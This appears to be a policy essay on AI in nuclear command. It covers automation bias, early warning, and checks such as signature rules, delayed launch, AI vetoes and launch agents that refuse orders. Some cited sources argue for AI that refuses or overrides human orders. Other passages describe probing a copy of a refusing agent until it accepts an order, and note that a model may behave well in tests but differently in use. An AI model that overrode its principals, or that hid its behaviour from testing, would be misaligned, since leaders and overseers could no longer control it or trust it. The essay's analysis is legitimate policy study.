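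None of these formulas specifies how long before a launch the human decision must come, or how much it may cover. Vaddi imagines autonomous weapons already near their targets when a president approves "option 1A". The weapons might then find and strike each target without further approval. No American nuclear weapon works this way, and he was speculating about a world 30 years from now. McGuire would keep a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, but he thinks only the first decision to use nuclear weapons is clearly reserved for a human. Once a nuclear war has begun, he expects leaders to delegate many decisions, some perhaps to AI.

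A standing order creates the same problem before a war. A leader who instructs a machine to retaliate whenever certain sensors detect an attack has made a human decision, possibly years before the launch. The General Assembly's wording might not exclude this, because the machine could be said to execute a decision rather than initiate one. Russia's promise is no clearer, since its leaders could switch on an automatic system in a crisis and call that the decisive human judgment. In most accounts of Perimeter, duty officers take the final step, but the Russian pledge does not mention them.

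The promises may also rule out AI that can refuse an order. If an intent-aligned AI withheld a launch because it believed the president had been misled, no human would have decided to stop the launch. The American formula covers the president's decisions to "terminate" nuclear use as well as to "initiate" it. A lawyer could reasonably argue that an AI with a veto violates human control as much as one that launches on its own. On this reading, the promises favor obedient AI because it leaves both decisions with the leader.

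### What is known about AI in US nuclear command

The public record on AI in American nuclear command consists mostly of general statements by officials. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, told Congress that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". In the testimony, which Hays quotes at length, Cotton promised to keep AI subordinate to human authority and repeated the pledge to keep a human in the loop. He also said there were opportunities to "bridge the gap" to integrating AI into the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that the architecture still contained little AI.

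A year later, his successor told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help analyze vast streams of data, as Kimball reports. Strategic Command does much besides sending launch orders, and the statement does not identify a warning system, planning tool or communications link that depends on AI.

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks in a 2026 interview that nuclear applications were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They said some work on nuclear command continued, such as in cybersecurity. They added that the Pentagon had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for its recent operations in Iran.

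Kimball describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as "racing" to integrate AI into nuclear command as well as conventional forces. Scharre and Depp's account seems more reliable for the United States because it separates the nuclear work from the rest. Shanahan went further in September 2025, writing that there was no evidence any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. That is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony six months earlier, unless "directly" excludes the analysis and decision support that Cotton had in mind.

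No public list shows which American nuclear command systems use AI, what the AI does in each, or who checks its output. The US Air Force owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, according to Shanahan, and many ordinary military networks also feed information to them. Even less is public about the other nuclear states' systems. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the American promise to keep a human in the loop for "informing" the president describes a working safeguard or an intention.

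Shanahan worries most about AI outside the nuclear system. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to summarize reports about a foreign army, and a planner might base an assessment on the summary. By the time the assessment reaches the president, everyone may have forgotten that a machine wrote part of it. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options. Without disclosure, people who would normally check a machine's work have no reason to check this work.

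### How doubt can weaken while people stay

To question an alarm, a person needs to see the evidence behind it. Petrov doubted the 1983 alarm partly because it showed only five missiles. If an AI had combined the satellite data into a single message that an attack was under way, with 99% confidence, he might never have seen the missile count, even though there would still have been a human in the loop.

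AI filtering can also make human checks on a warning less independent. If a watch officer, a general and a president's adviser all rely on the same AI-generated summary, an error in it can mislead all three. One of them may be more skeptical than the others, but will have no separate evidence to support that skepticism.

Machine-written options could affect the next stage. Kimball describes a president with little time who receives a menu of strikes devised by algorithms. Presidents already choose from prepared options, but an AI might write new ones during the crisis. Military lawyers review today's war plans in advance, and officers rely on that review when they presume that an order is legal. Lawyers might not have time to study a new option, while officers further down might still assume that they had reviewed it. Kimball adds that a machine's menu may leave out more creative, human-centered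 solutions. An adviser can suggest an option that is not on the list only if he has time to think of one.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment or other evidence, would weaken doubt even where people can see the raw data. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, reports an experiment in which students watched a set of gauges during a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that told them when something needed attention. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, while students without an aid responded to the same events 97% of the time. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and they knew the gauges were always right.

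These were students with nothing at stake, so the percentages do not carry over to trained officers. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested a task closer to a military decision. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, some with advice from an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to trust it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. That is mildly encouraging, because a military can train its officers. But the participants were members of the public, and there is very little public evidence on how missile-warning crews or senior commanders respond to an AI's advice.

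The best-known military evidence comes from accidents. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defense units supervised by human operators shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that the system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. The accidents show that trained soldiers with the power to hold fire can fail to use it, though two cases cannot establish how often operators defer to a machine when they shouldn't.

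Time pressure makes automation bias worse. An officer who has ten minutes can call a radar station and ask what its operators see, but with one minute he has to accept the machine's answer or reject it on instinct. The UN General Assembly expressed concern that AI could shorten the time available to act and respond, especially when deciding whether to launch.

### The case for better warning

Supporters of AI in nuclear command argue that it could improve human judgment. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong because he expects AI to be hugely beneficial for early warning. Vaddi points out that people need minutes to combine intelligence from many sources, and that a model might do it faster and perhaps more accurately. A missile's flight time limits how much time AI could add, but if an AI identified an attack two minutes earlier, a president with six minutes to decide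 would have eight. He might use the extra two to wait for radar to confirm a satellite report.

The argument for using AI is easier to accept outside the launch decision. Lin sees room for it in predictive maintenance, planning and nuclear surety, provided people still use their own judgment in critical decisions. Shanahan thinks the dangers of faster decisions and less human involvement probably outweigh the benefits, but accepts that AI could make early warning more consistent and weapons safer.

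Supporters also respond to the fear that AI will give enemies new ways to deceive a warning system. McGuire notes that AI can detect false information as well as produce it. Vaddi thinks scholars may have focused too much on cyber weaknesses, given how limited the proposed uses of AI are. That view is reasonable for a tool that only sorts reports, but less so for one whose output reaches the president without another source to compare it with.

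The effect of better warning depends on how people respond to it. Suppose a warning system produces one false alarm a year and officers catch 99 out of 100. A false alarm then reaches the leadership as a real attack about once in 100 years. If an AI cut false alarms to one every ten years and officers remained as careful, one would get through only once in 1,000 years. But if officers came to trust the AI so much that they caught only 80 out of 100, one would get through every 50 years, twice as often as before. With these invented numbers, the AI reduces the false alarms that reach the leadership only if officers catch more than 90% of those it produces.

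Officers would find it hard to stay that careful when they saw a false alarm only once in ten years, but they would be right to do so. If a real attack came once in 100 years, ten out of 11 alarms from the improved system would still be false. But if engineers cut false alarms to one in 1,000 years, ten out of 11 alarms would be real, and an officer who habitually doubted them would mostly be delaying the response to an attack.

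The supporters are right that better warning can make doubt better informed, if officers can see why the AI reached its conclusion and check it against their own evidence. This would mainly help warning staff, senior advisers and the president. Launch crews receive a coded order without the evidence behind it, so better warning would not help them judge whether the order rests on a mistake.

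## Ways to keep a refusal in an automated chain

Launch crews see too little to judge an order, so a state that replaced them with obedient machines could try to add a better check elsewhere. It could require more people to sign the order, delay its execution, give an AI the power to stop a launch but never to start one, or build launch agents that refuse certain orders. These designs stop different kinds of wrongful launch, but all of them can also stop or weaken a proper one. Each can also be switched off, often by the leader it is supposed to restrain.

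### Adding signatures to the order

*Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017), published days after the Senate's hearing on launch authority, proposed that two cabinet members certify any presidential order to use nuclear weapons first. The secretary of defense would certify that the order is valid, meaning that it really came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it is legal. Either could delegate this task. The rule would not apply while the country was under attack.

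Betts, a political scientist, and Waxman, a law professor, wanted to prevent both a rash first strike and the refusal of a president's order without clear legal backing. They thought such a refusal by officers would badly damage civilian control. Under their rule, an officer who received an order without the certificates would have firm grounds to delay it. In *President and Bomb*, a longer version of the argument in *Foreign Affairs*, they call the present custom of consulting advisers "only a speed bump" and ask for a "circuit breaker". The delay might give the cabinet time to use the 25th Amendment, which provides for removing a president who cannot do his job.

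The extra signatures help prevent reckless first strikes and unauthorized ones, since a hacker or an aide with the president's codes would have to deceive the secretary too. They do little to prevent mistaken use. *President and Bomb* lists faulty sensors among the dangers that more signatures would guard against, but the proposal lets a president retaliate alone, and a president who believes a false alarm thinks he is retaliating.

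An automated chain could enforce a requirement for several officials' approval more strictly than people do. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2020) proposed that the Pentagon's war room send a president's launch order to the crews only if two other high-level officials confirmed it. A duty officer in that room might give way if the president shouted that there was no time. An obedient AI would still enforce the check, provided its designers had defined a valid order as one that carries the digital signatures of the president and both officials.

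An order that needs two officials' signatures may fail because one of them is out of reach. If the president has a 90% chance of reaching each official in time, and the two chances are independent, he has only an 81% chance of reaching both. An equally reachable alternate for each would raise this to 98%. But alternates weaken the check if the president may turn to them after a refusal. Suppose each official and alternate independently refuses half of all reckless orders. With two officials and no alternates, a quarter of those orders get both signatures. If the president can try each official's alternate after a refusal, 56% do. Alternates should therefore be able to sign only when the official is unreachable.

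The president can most easily defeat the arrangement by replacing the officials. Davis, who also thinks first use should need someone else's assent, concedes that a president could replace his secretary of defense. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026) expresses doubt, for the same reason, that an officer's refusal would stop a determined president. It recommends consulting the leaders of Congress, whom the president cannot dismiss.

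In an automated chain, much would depend on who controls the list of keys the machines accept. If a new secretary's key worked immediately, the president could dismiss one secretary and get the next one's signature within the hour. If new keys took two days to become active, he would have to wait, and people would notice. A two-day wait would be too long for retaliation but seems acceptable for a first strike.

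### Different rules for first use and retaliation

The procedure for first use can be slower because the leader chooses when to strike. Taking an hour to find the attorney general usually does him little harm. But if missiles are already on their way, he may have about six minutes to decide, and his silos could be destroyed during the search.

Members of Congress have tried to restrict first use for more than 50 years. In 1972, Senator William Fulbright sought a law to bar the president from using nuclear forces without a declaration of war (Whitlark 2019). The *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, a bill from Senator Ed Markey and six colleagues, would ban federal spending on a first-use strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*, a House bill, is closer to Betts and Waxman's idea. It would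 let the president strike first once the secretary of defense had certified to congressional leaders, at most seven days beforehand, that the decision was valid and legal.

Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, saw a gap in rules that depend on a declaration of war. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate*, he imagined a president deciding, years into a war, on a nuclear strike that is "ill-conceived in the extreme". The Senate bill partly closes this gap, because Congress would have to authorize the strike as well as the war. The House bill leaves it open because, according to congress.wiki's summary (2025), its rule does not apply once Congress has declared war.

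The bills also define first use differently. Under the Senate bill, a strike counts as first use unless the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that there has been a nuclear strike on the United States or an ally. Read literally, this probably includes launch on warning, since nothing has yet exploded, so the bill would give some protection against false alarms. It would also count retaliation for a real attack as first use if the attack had killed either official. The House bill exempts launch on warning, which keeps a fast response possible but leaves false alarms unchecked.

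A machine that applied one rule to first use and another to retaliation would need a way to determine which situation it was in. If the president's word were enough, he could escape the stricter rule by claiming that an attack was under way. If sensor data were enough, a false alarm would remove the check when it was most needed. If two officials had to confirm the attack, killing them could block retaliation. Requiring two officials seems the least bad option for a country with submarines at sea, because its forces can wait until successors take over, but a country with only a few exposed missiles cannot wait.

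Preemption, a strike to stop an attack that is about to begin, is the hardest case because the president needs to act quickly but the enemy has not yet used a nuclear weapon. Betts and Waxman accept that their rule could cause trouble here, but argue that forces able to survive a first strike make preemption less necessary, and that the military should prepare to preempt with conventional weapons. A conventional strike might leave some enemy missiles intact, but they consider an unnecessary nuclear war the greater risk.

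A law restrains a launch only if someone acts on it. *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*, a partisan opinion piece in Common Dreams, includes a draft law under which no "member of the Armed Forces" may carry out a first-use order. An AI agent is not a member of the armed forces. An obedient agent that checks signatures would also carry out a correctly signed order that Congress had made illegal, unless someone changed its software. Congress would have to require that change and make sure the Pentagon made it.

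A law requiring signatures for a launch might not succeed. According to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department of Defense*, the Trump administration has responded to recent defense statutes by denying that Congress can limit its power, or by refusing to comply. The article notes that Congress must then fall back on funding, oversight and impeachment. These take far longer than a launch. The law would be more effective if it had already led engineers to build the signature requirement into the launch system, because a president who ignored the law would still need people to remove the requirement.

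### Ordering now and launching later

Delay can help against false alarms, which most first-use rules don't address. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thinks presidents face a bad choice between launching at once and doing nothing. An uncertain president might ignore a real attack or answer a false warning with missiles that nobody can recall. *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) proposes a third option, called "decide under attack". The president orders a response, but the forces wait a few hours before carrying it out. If no warheads land, he cancels the order. If the attack is real and kills him, the response goes ahead. If he survives, he can change it based on what has happened.

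The delayed force would consist of submarine missiles, bombers that took off right away and any silo missiles that survived. The "always" side therefore loses the missiles that the enemy destroys during the wait. Davis finds a delay of many hours reasonable after a surprise attack, and would allow launching under attack only as an option in an extreme alert. The United States seems able to accept the drawbacks of both proposals because it has submarines.

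Winnefeld would let a president who is certain of an attack skip the delay and launch immediately, but a confident, mistaken AI warning might make the president certain. The delay also wouldn't stop a leader who knows the facts and wants to strike, although a similar delay before a first strike might give an enraged leader time to calm down.

The one remaining danger Winnefeld sees is that a false warning leads to a launch order that nobody can cancel, because the president then dies without a successor or the whole command system fails. He considers the chance of this combination minuscule. That is reasonable if the events are accidental, but not if a saboteur fakes the warning and cuts the command links.

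Obedient agents would suit this plan in some ways, since they would not fire early out of fear and would stop when the cancellation arrived. The cancellation would need the same protection against forgery as the launch order, because an enemy who could forge it could prevent retaliation for a real attack. If no cancellation came, human crews would have an advantage. An obedient AI would launch when the time ran out, but a submarine crew might find ordinary radio stations still broadcasting after three hours and wonder whether there had been an attack at all.

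### A veto that cannot start a launch

Under one-way delegation, an AI may question or block a launch order but can never issue one. The forces still need the leader's signature, so the AI cannot cause a launch by acting on its own. Like any AI that can refuse, it would need evidence the leader lacked to stop a mistaken launch, and its own standard for judging orders to stop a reckless one. It might also catch a forged order that did not fit the situation.

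In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), the legal scholars Grimal and Pollard compare a machine that rejects a mistaken order to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which takes over to correct a pilot's error. They acknowledge in a footnote that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 MAX fleet in 2019. A faulty reading from one sensor could make the software push the plane's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and 346 people died in two crashes. A machine with a veto over nuclear launches could likewise overrule people who were right.

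An occasional random fault might do little harm, because proper launch orders are rare. But if every launch site ran the same software, one fault could block all of them at once. Engineers could not rule this out by inspection because, according to Davis, the software in nuclear command is already too complex for anyone to verify fully.

A hacked veto is worse, because an enemy could use it to stop the country from launching its weapons on the day of the attack. Betts and Waxman mention the danger that outsiders might block a legitimate launch in today's system, and say the size of that danger is hard to know. A veto would add to it by giving attackers a component already built to block launches.

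An enemy might not need to break in if it knew which alarms the veto would reject as false. If the veto rejected any alarm that showed only a few missiles, as Petrov did in 1983, an enemy could open with five missiles aimed at command posts and send the rest while the machine was blocking the response. If the veto required radar confirmation, the enemy could jam the radars. Designers could make the veto expire at the first nuclear explosion on home soil, which is much harder to hide, but the country would then lose whatever those first warheads destroyed, as it would under Winnefeld's delay.

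A country could also let people override the AI's veto. If the president alone could do so, the veto would be only a request for confirmation, which might expose a mistake but would not stop a reckless order. If he also needed two other officials to sign, the signature rule would apply only when the AI objected. Suppose the AI wrongly objected to 1 in 100 proper orders and the president could get both signatures 81% of the time. The veto would then block about 1 proper order in 500. If an enemy hacked the AI so that it objected to every order, the override would reduce the share of proper orders blocked from 100% to 19%, or to a higher figure if the attack had made the officials harder to reach.

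Another option is to apply the veto only to silo missiles, not to submarines. Someone who hacked the veto could then disable only part of the arsenal. A veto over the whole arsenal may also make a rival doubt that an attack would bring retaliation. But with a partial veto, a reckless leader would give the launch order to the submarines instead.

If an AI could veto launch orders, officers might also take the lack of a veto as approval and stop questioning the orders themselves. In Small Wars Journal's *Command and Control and AI, Oh My!* (2025), retired US Army officer Christopher Heatherly worries that superiors will not support commanders who go against an AI's advice, so humans will end up "rubberstamping" the machine's decisions.

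Heatherly proposes "Petrov's Law", which requires humans to make the final decision to "preserve or take life". Read strictly, the law would also forbid a machine veto that nobody can override, although his main concern is machines that kill.

### Agents that refuse by themselves

Designers could build the refusal into the agents that pass on or carry out the order, rather than place a veto beside the chain of command. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz, researchers at a US national laboratory, treat Petrov's decision as an act of disobedience and ask whether military AI systems that control dangerous weapons could allow humans to disobey in this way. They suggest that if the weapons are too dangerous for that, one must question whether anyone should build such systems at all.

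Keeping a refusal in an automated chain can mean leaving a human operator free to overrule the system. Designers can do this by giving a person the evidence and the power to stop a launch. It can also mean letting the AI itself disobey, which is much harder. An AI that refuses only in circumstances its designers have listed is still following instructions. If they leave the decision to its judgment instead, they cannot say in advance what it will do, and a military would have trouble accepting such a launch agent.

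The argument against building such systems is strongest for posts like Petrov's, where a person can compare the alarm with other evidence. It is weaker for launch crews, who receive only a code.

Grimal and Pollard argue that robots should sometimes refuse orders, and they treat nuclear launch as the most extreme case. They start from the rules on when soldiers may disobey, which differ between countries. An American soldier may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, whereas in German practice an order must respect human dignity and be of "use for service". A machine built to the German standard would presumably refuse more often.

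The proposed "robot rules of engagement" assign each determination to a separate subsystem. The AI would keep checking the target and whether the expected harm was proportionate, and would look for human flaws behind the order, such as revenge or self-preservation. It should reject even a lawful order that showed signs of human error, which goes well beyond a soldier's existing duty to disobey unlawful orders.

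The test for revenge would be hard to apply in a nuclear war. A coded order doesn't show the president's mood, so the AI would need access to his conversations. An order to retaliate for destroyed cities may well look like revenge, even if the president gives it to stop further attacks. An AI that rejected vengeful orders might therefore block the retaliation that deterrence depends on.

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that designers morally ought to give AI limits. It points out that a good subordinate must sometimes refuse an unethical or illegal order and take responsibility for doing so. The paper holds that an AI cannot take responsibility in that sense, but that designers can still limit what it will do. Chatbots already decline some requests, and one researcher has proposed "ethical regulators" to keep autonomous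 weapons from attacking illegitimate targets.

Earp and colleagues also identify the main weaknesses of such limits. The limits usually bind the people who use a system but not the designers who can change it, they may be easy to get around, and people disagree about what they should forbid. In a launch chain, the president is the user, so a built-in refusal would move part of his authority to whoever writes and updates the software.

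The legislature could write the machine's rules for refusing orders openly, as it writes the laws that bind officers. This works fairly well for plain prohibitions, because the machine would enforce a limit that the president already has to respect. It works less well for a standard such as proportionality. Someone would have to turn the standard into a test a machine can apply, for instance by deciding how many civilian deaths a given target justifies, and so settle a question the law leaves to judgment.

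A leader with access to a copy of the software could also learn what triggers a refusal. Suppose an agent rejects 95% of the ways the leader's staff might describe a reckless strike. If the staff try 100 independent descriptions on the copy, the chance that it accepts at least one is over 99%, because 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006. They can then send an accepted description to the real agents. An agent that received only a signed code could not be persuaded this way, but it would also lack the information it needs to refuse a reckless order.

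### Removing a check without anyone noticing

The table compares the designs with ordinary human doubt.

| Check | Launches it can stop | Cost to the "always" side | Who could switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures for first use | Reckless first strikes, some unauthorized launches | Delay or failure if officials are out of reach | A president who replaces officials, or whoever controls the keys |
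| First-use law | Reckless first strikes | May block urgent preemption | A president who ignores it, if others comply |
| Delayed response | Mistaken retaliation | Weapons destroyed during the wait | The president, by ordering an immediate launch |
| One-way AI veto | Mistaken launches, some unauthorized ones | Possibly the whole arsenal, if an enemy hacks or tricks it | Anyone allowed to override it or change its software |
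| AI agents that refuse | Whatever their rules or training cover | Wrongful refusals, repeated in every copy | Whoever writes or updates the software |
| Human doubt | Any kind, but unreliably | Refusals that nobody can predict | A leader who dismisses or screens out doubters |

Human doubt is the least dependable of these checks, but it is harder to remove in secret than a rule in software. A president who wanted more compliant officers would have to replace people, and those who lose their posts can talk to journalists or testify to Congress. War on the Rocks reports that members of both parties voiced concern when Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth declared that he would cut the number of generals and admirals by 20%. He did not drop the plan, but the plan was public. Screening and training can remove doubters more quietly, over years.

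A few engineers could remove an AI's refusal in an update without visibly changing the machines. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with the treaty that banned Soviet SS-20 missiles. The SS-20 looked identical to the permitted SS-25 from the outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. No comparable measurement shows what an AI will do. Inspectors could confirm that the software had not changed since its last test, but they could not confirm how it would respond to an untested order. Fujimoto and Benz also warn that a model may behave well in training and differently in use, so it might refuse in every test and still obey a real order.

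Leaders also cannot test an order on a human officer as they can on a copy of an AI. A general who hears a suspicious question may remember it, warn a colleague or prepare to refuse, so it is risky for a leader to find out in advance who would comply.

Designers could give software some of the same protection by requiring several institutions to sign any change to it, including at least one that the president does not control. The president could then remove the check only with the help of people who might refuse.
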